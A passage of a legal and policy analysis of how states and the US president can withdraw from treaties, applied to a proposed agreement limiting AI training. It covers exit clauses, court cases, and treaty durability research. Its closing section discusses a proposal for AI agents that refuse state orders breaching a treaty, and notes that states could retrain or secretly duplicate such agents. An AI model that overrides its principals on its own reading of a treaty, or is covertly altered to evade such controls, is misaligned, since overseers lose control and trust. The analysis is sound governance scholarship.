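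Hungary's parliament voted both times, but the government had a majority, so the votes caused little delay. Parliamentary approval matters more if ministers try to do without it. In October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it was leaving the ICC, after a dispute over its failure to arrest Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president. The opposition Democratic Alliance sued. South Africa's constitution requires parliament to approve most treaties before they bind the country but does not mention leaving them.

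In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held that South Africa's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court was unconstitutional and invalid. It reasoned that ministers who need parliament's approval to bind the country to a treaty also need it to withdraw. The government had planned to ask parliament during the one-year notice period, but the court held that approval had to come first. South Africa revoked the notice in March 2017 and remains a member. The British *Miller* ruling was narrower, because it depended on the effect of EU law inside the UK. The South African reasoning would cover any treaty that parliament had approved, including an AI agreement not yet enacted in domestic law.

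Article 91 of the Dutch constitution expressly requires parliament's prior approval both for joining a treaty and for leaving one. China has a similar rule for treaties that its legislature ratified. The German and Indian governments can give notice of withdrawal without parliament's approval, and the British government usually can too.

### Exit clauses proposed for AI

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A party may withdraw only because of extraordinary events and must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must show that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves, by handing over or permanently disabling its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Even then, the other parties may use force as a last resort if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the exit clauses they found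 in earlier treaties.

Finke recommends a much looser agreement, which would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the members and started building a data centre for them, members that gave notice at once would be free to train by the time it opened. Finke would include no exit clause if no outside country could build frontier AI.

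A member that already had large data centres could race without building anything, so construction times are a poor guide to how much warning the others need. Under Finke's terms, it could give notice, prepare its data and algorithms while inspectors watched its chips, and start a training run that the agreement prohibits the day after the four-month notice period ended. It could also wait for the fifth year and refuse to extend the agreement. The other members would have little time to change its mind, and an election would rarely fall within that time.

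A member that gave notice of withdrawal would gain only a small legal head start. A rival could treat the notice as an extraordinary event, give its own notice the next day and be free of the agreement one day after the first member. The main danger is that the rival would do this and the agreement would collapse within four months.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give the other parties a year before a withdrawal took effect, and on paper the departing state would end that year without the means to race. But a government that wants to race has no reason to withdraw lawfully if it would lose its chips. It would more likely declare the agreement suspended, as India did, or accuse a rival of cheating and rely on Article 60. In both cases it would keep its chips, and the inspectors might lose access immediately instead of after a year. The withdrawal terms are so demanding that they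 could make an unlawful exit more attractive than a lawful one.

The draft would also work badly against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The chips must go to a place that the Executive Council approves, and each of the two has a veto on the Council. Either could therefore give notice of withdrawal, veto every proposed place and keep its chips where they are.

The threat of force also has a legal problem. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its decisions bind all UN members. A group of states has no such authority and would have to justify force as self-defence. Most governments accept that justification only against an armed attack that has happened or is imminent, which would not cover a training run.

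Both proposals consider technical barriers, such as switches that let each side shut down the other's chips, or locks that need regular approval from several countries. Finke assumes that no such system will exist, and Scher and colleagues mention it only as an option. Such a system would stop a government that ignored the law, provided that its engineers could not remove the switch or lock, but a state would have to trust its rival with control over much of its own economy.

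A 12-month notice period without the duty to surrender chips would be a better compromise. The agreement could borrow the sunset clause of the Energy Charter Treaty and let inspectors keep visiting data centres for several years after a state left. A government determined to race might refuse them entry, but that would be a breach and a clear warning to other states. A government that had left for other reasons could admit them and show its rivals that it was still below the limit.

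## Who can take the United States out of an agreement

Under international law, a notice from the president would be enough to start the 12 months in clause 6 of the example agreement. American law determines whether the president may send that notice without anyone's permission. Article II of the Constitution sets out how a treaty is made but not how it ends.

Congress has ended treaties by itself only once, in 1798, when it declared during a conflict with France that four treaties no longer bound the United States. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate shared the decision with the president by telling him to give notice of withdrawal, permitting it, or approving it afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), William McKinley was the first president to act alone, when he ended parts of a commercial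 treaty with Switzerland in 1899. Over the following century, it became the norm for presidents to end treaties alone.

### Goldwater and Kucinich

In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing and end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could leave on a year's notice. Congress had asked to be consulted first, but only in a statute expressing its opinion. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A federal district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, and the appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling on 30 November 1979. Two weeks later, with the treaty due to end on 1 January, the Supreme Court ordered the district court to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court heard no oral argument, and no five justices agreed on the reasons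 for dismissal.

| Justices | Position in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) |
|---|---|
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart, Stevens | Dismiss, because ending a treaty is a political question |
| Powell | Dismiss, because Congress had not formally opposed Carter |
| Marshall | Dismiss, without giving reasons |
| Brennan | Rule for Carter, because only the president can recognise foreign governments |
| Blackmun, White | Hear full argument before deciding anything |

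William Rehnquist reasoned that judges had no legal standard to apply, because the Constitution contains no rule for ending treaties and different treaties might call for different procedures. He also argued that the treaty was a promise to use military force abroad, that ending it had no visible effect inside the country, and that Congress had its own means of resisting a president.

Lewis Powell replied that, on Rehnquist's reasoning, it would also be a political question whether a president could put a defence treaty into effect after the Senate had rejected it, although Article II plainly settles that. Powell thought judges could interpret the Constitution here as they do elsewhere, and he would have decided the case if Congress had formally challenged the president.

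A dispute over withdrawal from an AI agreement would differ from Goldwater v. Carter on both points. A training limit would have large effects on American companies, which would weaken Rehnquist's reason for staying out. Congress could also legislate in advance, which would supply the formal challenge that Powell found missing.

Lower courts have nevertheless tended to follow Rehnquist. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Nixon's 1972 agreement on missile defences. Representative Dennis Kucinich and about 30 colleagues sued. In *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002), John Bates, a federal district judge in Washington, dismissed the case because the members lacked standing (they had suffered no injury of their own that would entitle them to sue) and because the dispute was a political question. The United States had left the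 treaty six months before he ruled.

### Koh's argument that exit must mirror entry

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former State Department legal adviser, argued in a 2018 essay that the president has "no general unilateral power to terminate or withdraw from any international agreement". He proposed a "mirror image rule", under which leaving an agreement would take about as much approval as joining it did (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*). For an Article II treaty, that would mean approval by two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

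The case against letting a president withdraw from a treaty alone begins with the Supremacy Clause, which makes both treaties and statutes the law of the land. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, because repeal takes the same procedure as enactment. Defenders of presidential power reply that the clause ranks treaties above state law without making them like statutes in every respect. Congress can pass a statute over a president's veto, but nobody can conclude a treaty against the president's will, and the president may decline to ratify even after the Senate consents. On this view, the Senate only gives permission. Treaties and statutes do differ in these ways, but that does not establish that permission to join a treaty includes permission to leave it.

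Koh's supporters also argue from the structure of the Constitution that the same check should govern joining and leaving a treaty, because both change what the country owes to others and, if the treaty is self-executing, the law that American judges apply. Critics usually reply that the Senate must approve the appointment of a cabinet secretary, but the president can dismiss one alone. Some add that only the president can speak for the country to foreign governments. That explains why the president sends the notice of withdrawal, but leaves open who may decide to send it.

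The framers' two-thirds requirement makes foreign commitments hard to take on, and the mirror rule would also make them hard to drop by applying that requirement to exit. Thirty-four senators could keep the country in a treaty that the president and the other 66 wanted to leave. Koh would allow an act of Congress as an alternative, which eases this problem but does not remove it, since most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

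Koh also argues that neither practice nor case law has settled the question. The courts in *Goldwater* and *Kucinich* did not decide whether the president had acted lawfully, and a court's refusal to rule gives a president no new power. Long practice is harder to dismiss, because the Supreme Court gives weight to how the branches have divided power over time. The Senate has also kept approving treaties with exit clauses, knowing that presidents claim the right to use them alone.

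Given that record, a court is unlikely to adopt the mirror rule when Congress has been silent on a treaty. A narrower version is more persuasive. Even if a president can leave a treaty when Congress has said nothing, the president may not be able to leave when Congress has forbidden it.

### Open Skies, NATO and the claim to exclusive power

Under the narrower version, which is close to section 313 of the *Restatement (Fourth)*, the president may withdraw from a treaty if international law permits it and neither the Senate's resolution of approval nor a statute limits withdrawal. Most scholars of US foreign relations law accept this.

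In 2020 the Justice Department rejected the idea that Congress can limit how a president leaves a treaty. The dispute concerned the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory and leave on six months' notice. In December 2019 Congress required the secretaries of state and defense to inform four committees at least 120 days before the United States gave that notice. The Trump administration informed Congress and the other members on the same day, 22 May 2020, and the United States left that November.

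The department's Office of Legal Counsel defended this in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). It argued that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to execute treaties and conduct diplomacy, and that deciding to leave a treaty is part of both, so Congress could not delay the decision by even four months. It relied on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that only the president can recognise foreign states and struck down a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded in their passports as their place of birth. The office also knew of no treaty that had survived because Congress overruled a president who wanted to leave it.

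The comparison with recognition is weak because the Constitution gives the Senate an express role in making treaties but gives Congress none in recognising governments. In the passport case, the court also declined to accept that the president has exclusive control of diplomacy in general. The lack of precedent is better evidence, but it can support either side, because presidents had seldom faced a law against leaving and the executive branch had not publicly claimed an exclusive power before 2020.

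Congress took no formal action over Open Skies, but in December 2023 it passed the first statute that forbids a president to leave a treaty. Section 1250A of the annual defence act bars the president from suspending or ending American membership of the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars spending money on an unauthorised exit and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days ahead. No court has ruled on the law, and the Justice Department had not withdrawn its 2020 opinion when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the matter in February 2026.

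A judge who reached the merits would probably start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 Supreme Court case that blocked Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden the act. When Congress has forbidden an act, the president can win only by relying on a power that belongs to the president alone. Bush's and Carter's exits fell into the uncertain category, but leaving NATO in defiance of section 1250A would fall into the forbidden one.

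Congress has a somewhat better argument than the president on whether it can limit withdrawal from a treaty. But the Supreme Court has found that the president has exclusive power over recognizing foreign governments, dismissing certain officials and, in *Trump v. United States* (2024), discussing prosecutions with the Justice Department. A majority that wanted to make treaty withdrawal an exclusive power too could cite those decisions.

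### In and out of the climate agreements

The climate agreements show how much a president can do when Congress has set no limits.

| Step | President | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the UN climate convention | George H. W. Bush, after a Senate vote | March 1994 |
| Joins the Paris Agreement | Barack Obama | November 2016 |
| Leaves Paris | Donald Trump | November 2020 |
| Rejoins Paris | Joe Biden | February 2021 |
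| Leaves Paris again | Trump | 27 January 2026 |
| Leaves the UN climate convention | Trump | Due 27 February 2027 |

The Senate approved the convention in 1992 by a voice vote without opposition. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set up a system of national emissions plans under that convention. Obama joined it as an executive agreement, so each later president could reverse the previous one's decision with a letter to the United Nations. Biden sent his letter on his first day in office. Trump's second withdrawal reached the United Nations a week after his second inauguration, according to its notice *United States of America* (2025).

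The Paris Agreement restricts withdrawal only by delaying it. A country must be a party for three years before it can give notice, and withdrawal takes effect a year after that notice. Trump announced his first withdrawal in June 2017, but these rules kept the United States in the agreement until the day after the 2020 election. When he returned to office in 2025, the three years had already passed under Biden, so only the one-year wait remained.

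On 7 January 2026 Trump went further, in a memorandum printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It ordered the government to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The list includes the climate convention, research networks, UN offices and the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. For UN entities, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, which did not release the country from a treaty.

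Formal notice came seven weeks later. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) dates the withdrawal from the convention to 27 February 2026, with effect from 27 February 2027. The United States remains a party until then, and would be the first country to leave.

The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Illegally Quits World's Bedrock Climate Treaty* called the exit unlawful as soon as Trump announced it. Nobody appears to have sued over the withdrawal itself by early December 2026, mostly for practical reasons. Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, asked several scholars who could bring a case. Koh suggested that members of Congress might argue that Trump had nullified the Senate's vote. A private person would have difficulty, because climate change harms everybody and courts require an injury particular to the person suing.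 A state could point to flood damage, but the convention does not oblige its members to cut emissions by any set amount, so the state would struggle to show that the exit caused the damage or that a court order would repair it. Curtis Bradley of the University of Chicago expected even a plaintiff with standing to lose, either because judges would call the dispute a political question or because they would side with Trump.

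The exit has instead come up in another lawsuit, in which the Justice Department is trying to strike down a New York law that charges energy companies for the effects of their past emissions. According to Clark (2026), in *DOJ: Treaty withdrawal bolsters case against NY climate law*, the department argues that leaving the convention strengthens its case, and New York cites the same exit in its defence. If the department's argument succeeds, a president who left an AI agreement could try it against a state that kept its own limit on AI training.

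### Rejoining without a new vote

The next dispute is whether a later president could rejoin the climate convention without going back to the Senate. Rejoining is easy under international law, since membership resumes 90 days after the country deposits a new instrument, and membership in the Paris Agreement can resume 30 days after that.

Sue Biniaz, a former deputy climate envoy, and Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that the Senate's 1992 resolution remains valid unless the Senate repeals it. The resolution approved membership without limiting it to one unbroken period. Galbraith has also argued, in a remark that Scientific American reprinted, that a president could otherwise "forever cancel the act of the Senate" by leaving for a single day.

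No court has decided whether leaving a treaty uses up the Senate's consent. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Inside Climate News that he regards the question as open (*As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*). *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026) notes that there is no Supreme Court precedent on rejoining. Galbraith's reading fits the resolution's text and seems fair, because if one president can leave without the Senate, it is hard to see why another should need 67 votes to rejoin.

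Her argument would be weaker for the example agreement. The technical body might have lowered the training limit several times while the United States was away, and senators could fairly object that they had never approved membership on those terms. The Senate could avoid this dispute by stating in its original resolution whether its consent covers a return. Rejoining would also do less good than rejoining a climate agreement, because companies would keep any models they had trained in the meantime.

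### What Congress could write into an AI agreement's approval

Congress can protect the training limit without restricting the president's power to give notice. If the implementing statute states the limit as a number, the limit would survive withdrawal, as it would in Britain and India. Laws that refer to NATO would likewise remain law after an exit. Congress can also legislate afterwards, as it did in 1979 when it responded to the end of the Taiwan treaty by passing the Taiwan Relations Act, which promises the island defensive arms.

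The weakness of this approach is that a president might not enforce the law. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and renewed the order until a sale went through a year later. A president who had left an AI agreement could likewise decline to enforce the training limit. Companies would still have reason to be cautious, because a later president might prosecute them for breaking it.

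If Congress wants to keep the country in the agreement as well, it can forbid the president to leave without its approval, as section 1250A does for NATO. In an Article II treaty, the Senate could put the same condition in its resolution of approval. The *Restatement* accepts either method, but the Justice Department rejects both, and objected in 1979 when senators considered such a condition for SALT II, the second nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union. A statute would be somewhat safer for an AI agreement, because the department's 2020 opinion distinguishes laws that regulate foreign commerce from laws that merely instruct the president on diplomacy. A ban on leaving that formed part of a licensing system for AI chips and training would look more like a regulation of foreign commerce.

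A law that only required the president to notify Congress would add little. The Trump administration ignored the 120-day notice rule for the Open Skies Treaty and faced no penalty, because the statute set none. A better law would end a power that the president values, such as emergency authority over AI exports, if the president left the agreement without Congress's approval. The Justice Department concedes that Congress may attach reasonable conditions to benefits it is free to withhold, although it was discussing trade negotiations.

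Negotiators could write into Clause 6 of the agreement that a withdrawal notice counts only if the state's legislature has approved it. A president who acted alone would then be breaking the treaty instead of using a right under it, which would remove the *Restatement*'s main support for unilateral exits. The other parties could also treat the notice as void. Some governments would refuse such a clause, and the Justice Department might still argue, as it has before, that a president can choose to breach a treaty.

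### Who would have standing to sue

A ban on leaving is of little use if nobody can take a violation to court. Individual members of Congress would have trouble suing, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that legislators generally cannot sue over an injury that all of them share, such as a loss of power by their chamber. A suit by the Senate or the House as a body has better prospects, because the president would have nullified its vote by leaving anyway.

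The version of the NATO law that first passed the Senate included a procedure for authorising such a suit, but negotiators from the two houses dropped it. An AI statute should include one and let each house use it alone. But a house whose majority supported the president would probably never use it. Congress could let a minority sue in the house's name, but judges might doubt that a minority represents the whole house.

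Private plaintiffs can sue without a vote in Congress, and Congress can pass statutes that give them rights to enforce. In 2012, in an earlier round of the passport case, the Supreme Court held that the dispute was not a political question because the family was asking judges to enforce a specific statutory right. An AI statute could, for example, let companies buy advanced chips across borders without a licence as long as both countries belonged to the agreement. A chip maker that lost those sales because of an unlawful exit would have an injury a court could measure. So would a person with a pending claim under clause 5, if that claim rested on the treaty alone. An AI safety group would again struggle to prove an injury.

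The more of the agreement Congress copies into permanent statutes, the less anyone loses when the president withdraws from it, and the harder it is to find a plaintiff to challenge the withdrawal. Congress should still give priority to the permanent statute, because it works without a lawsuit, and use the chip licences to give someone grounds to sue.

A plaintiff would also need to win before the notice of withdrawal takes effect. Until then, an American court could order the government to revoke the notice, as South Africa revoked its own. Goldwater's case went through three courts within the Taiwan treaty's one-year notice period. With the four months' notice that Finke proposes for an AI agreement, the United States would probably be out before an appeals court had ruled.

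## How long binding commitments last

The rules on withdrawal determine when a government may leave an agreement. Researchers have tried to find out how often governments do leave, and whether some kinds of promise last longer than others, by counting exits, surveying exit clauses and comparing how long agreements stay in force.

### How often states leave

United Nations records for 1945 to 2004 list 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. In a stricter count, which runs to 2010 and includes only unilateral exits, there were 572 exits and 74,255 ratifications, or about one for every 130. Much of the difference probably comes from administrative exits. For example, a country that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the older version. The larger total would include that exit, although the country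 gave up no commitment.

Exits are also concentrated in a few treaties. By 2004, 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded since 1945, or 3.5%, had lost at least one member. The share was 14% for treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found in a 2019 study that one state's withdrawal from an international organisation tends to lead to others. The five countries that left the landmine ban within two months of one another fit that pattern.

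These low withdrawal rates are weak evidence of how long a limit on AI training would last, because many treaties require little of their members and give them no reason to leave. The totals also omit threats to leave and notices that governments revoked before leaving. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the convention on airlines' liability to passengers, obtained the changes it wanted and took the notice back. A government that won a higher training limit in this way would not appear in the figures.

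### Exit clauses and planned endings

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About 70% have a withdrawal clause. Most also have an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book.

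Exit clauses may help to attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that a right to leave insures a state against other members' departure or a change in circumstances, while a long notice period protects it from a partner's sudden exit. Finke proposes four months' notice for an AI agreement and places that period at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice.

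An end date can also make a promise more credible. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that states do best with a fixed term when they cannot predict how the gains from an agreement will shift. The 1962 coffee agreement set export quotas to stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, while many African producers, whose harvests were growing, wanted room to expand. Both sides could accept quotas for a limited period, and new agreements changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% across these agreements, but the cooperation continued.

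AI is at least as unpredictable as the coffee market, which favours a fixed term for the training limit. But an AI developer could spend the last year of the term stockpiling chips and data for when the limit expired, and Finke accepts that an expiry date would give companies something to prepare for and lobby around. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring the parties to set a new limit every few years and keeping the old one in force until they agreed on its replacement.

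### Whether the treaty form makes a promise last

The United States can make the same promise through an Article II treaty or an executive agreement. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long the two kinds last, using 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He used survival analysis to estimate how long agreements lasted, counting an agreement as ended once it disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of current agreements. Article II treaties lasted significantly longer, even after he controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president and whether different parties controlled Congress and the White House.

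A working version of Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* attributes the difference to the political difficulty of winning the Senate's consent, since a president who makes the effort shows other governments that the promise is serious. The published 2019 version is, with good reason, more cautious about the cause.

Koremenos's main objection is that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. The coffee agreements would count as ending one after another, although each replaced the one before. Among the 76 agreements in Koremenos's own sample that include the United States, executive agreements dealt with unpredictable subjects and had end dates far more often than Article II treaties did. That alone could produce Nyarko's result. Nyarko's defence is that partners may choose a short term because they do not trust each other, so an expiry date can itself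 be a sign of unreliability. That may be true of some agreements, but it does not fit the coffee quotas or the routine food-aid deals that make up a good part of his executive agreements.

Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other party may have left, or both may have agreed on a replacement. The 2002 arms treaty with Russia, for example, ended when New START replaced it in 2011. The list can also be misleading because a treaty can stay on it after one party has stopped honouring it. New START remained in force for three years after Russia suspended its participation.

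A deeper problem is that the agreements made as treaties may differ from the others to begin with. Swaine suggests that presidents choose the Senate route when they are confident of winning, and that senators insist on it for agreements they consider important. Multilateral agreements, which are harder to replace, also take the treaty form more often. All of these agreements might have lasted longer in any form, so the treaty form may not be what makes them last.

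The signalling theory also assumes that other governments care which form Washington uses, but Swaine finds few cases in which they insisted on a Senate vote. Senators, not the Soviet Union, demanded the treaty form for SALT II in 1979. The Senate never voted on the treaty, so it never became binding. But the United States stayed within its main limits until late 1986, almost a year after it would have expired, because both sides still found it useful.

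An agreement's legal form does little to protect it from withdrawal. Bradley (2018) notes that congressional-executive agreements usually contain withdrawal clauses like those in Article II treaties, and that presidents have long invoked these clauses on their own. If approval does make an agreement last, the reason is probably the political support behind it. Hathaway, in *Presidential Power over International Law*, argues that agreements made in secret, with little input from Congress or the public, have difficulty building that support. By that reasoning, an AI agreement approved by wide margins in both houses should last about as long as one approved by the Senate alone.

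The climate agreements fit both views. American membership was far steadier in the UN convention, which the Senate approved, than in the Paris Agreement, which the Senate never voted on. Yet one president gave notice to leave both within 14 months. For other governments, 67 Senate votes would be evidence that Americans support an AI limit now, but would not guarantee that a later president will keep it.

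### Which promises change behaviour

A treaty can last for decades without achieving anything. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to make treaties more effective.

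The result is discouraging but only a rough guide, since few of the treaties in the review resemble a limit on AI training. Most such studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, so they can miss a treaty that changed behaviour in both groups. They also share Nyarko's selection problem, because countries choose which treaties to join.

The example agreement has inspectors but no penalties, which is normal for a security agreement. In Koremenos's sample, 63% of disarmament agreements involve an international organisation in monitoring, but security agreements contain formal punishments much less often than economic ones do. Hoffman's findings suggest adding a penalty, and the obvious one is to cut off a violator's supply of advanced chips. Members would then also have a commercial reason to stay, as they do in trade treaties.

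### What a statute preserves

National constitutions increasingly restrict withdrawal from treaties. Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg surveyed the rules in about a hundred countries over two centuries and found that most still let the executive withdraw on its own, but a growing minority require parliament's approval. The survey does not test whether those rules keep countries in treaties. Hungary's parliament, for instance, approved the exit that its successor cancelled.

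An implementing statute can keep a commitment in force after a country leaves the treaty, as happened in the Philippines. In 2009 the country passed Republic Act 9851, which made genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity offences under Philippine law and allowed the authorities to surrender suspects to an international court. It joined the International Criminal Court in 2011 and left in 2019, but the act remained in force. When police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and flew him to The Hague, the government cited the act as part of its legal basis. Duterte's lawyers argued that a Philippine judge should have heard him before the surrender.

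A statute meant to hold a government to a treaty can fail, as one did in Canada. In 2007 opposition parties outvoted a minority government to pass the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act, which required ministers to publish plans for meeting Canada's emissions target under the Kyoto climate treaty. The government's plan openly fell short of the target. When an environmental group sued, the federal courts held that judging the plan was a matter for Parliament. In December 2011 the government, which by then had a majority, gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty, and a court later ruled that the act did not prevent this. Parliament repealed the act in June 2012, six months before the withdrawal took effect.

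The Canadian act gave duties to ministers who did not want to perform them. A statute carrying out clause 1 of the example agreement would bind companies directly, with a fixed number and criminal penalties, so a court could apply it without judging government policy. It would still need prosecutors to bring cases and a legislature willing to keep it.

### A treaty, a statute or both

Governments could put the training limit in a treaty, in national statutes, or in both.

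| Arrangement | Are companies bound? | What can other governments demand? | What if one government changes its mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty alone | Usually not | Full performance, inspections and 12 months' notice | It leaves after a year, and no limit remains there |
| Treaty and statutes | Yes | The same | It leaves after a year, but its statute remains until repeal |
| Matching statutes, no treaty | Yes | Nothing | It can repeal its statute without notice |

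A treaty alone would work adequately for clause 3, on incident notices, but most companies in the five jurisdictions could still legally exceed the training limit.

Matching statutes can last for decades without a treaty, but they create no legal obligations between countries. Since the 1970s, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have followed non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports, which they apply through their own licensing laws. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors although nearly all the other members objected, and they had no legal claim against it under the guidelines. Matching statutes on AI would also give nobody a right to send inspectors into another country's data centres.

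Domestic rules are also more durable in some countries than in others. If the United States and China adopted matching limits without a treaty, an American statute would probably be harder to abandon than a Chinese regulation, so American negotiators would have reason to ask for a Chinese statute in return.

A legislature might refuse to bind its own companies after a rival country had left the agreement, so the statute could allow it to suspend the limit by a quick vote. A vote would be safer than an automatic lapse, which would let one country's withdrawal end the limit everywhere.

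### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

All of these arrangements depend on officials and judges who are willing to act. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a commitment that would need fewer of them. States would deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) designed to follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. If a military or intelligence agency ordered a violation, its AI agents would refuse. The paper presents this as a way to make treaties credible without intrusive monitoring of how each state uses its AI.

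The main objection is that a state determined to cheat could retrain its agents, run a second set in secret or give the work to people. Its rivals would still need intrusive inspections to check which systems it was running. The paper acknowledges that serious technical, legal and political hurdles remain.

The proposal also fits the training limit poorly. It focuses on agents that states deploy, while clause 1 is mainly about companies, whose engineers could start a prohibited run themselves. An agent would also have to interpret the treaty, for instance to decide whether two linked training runs count as one. The paper suggests that states could set up special arbitral bodies to settle such questions, but the system would then depend on judges again.
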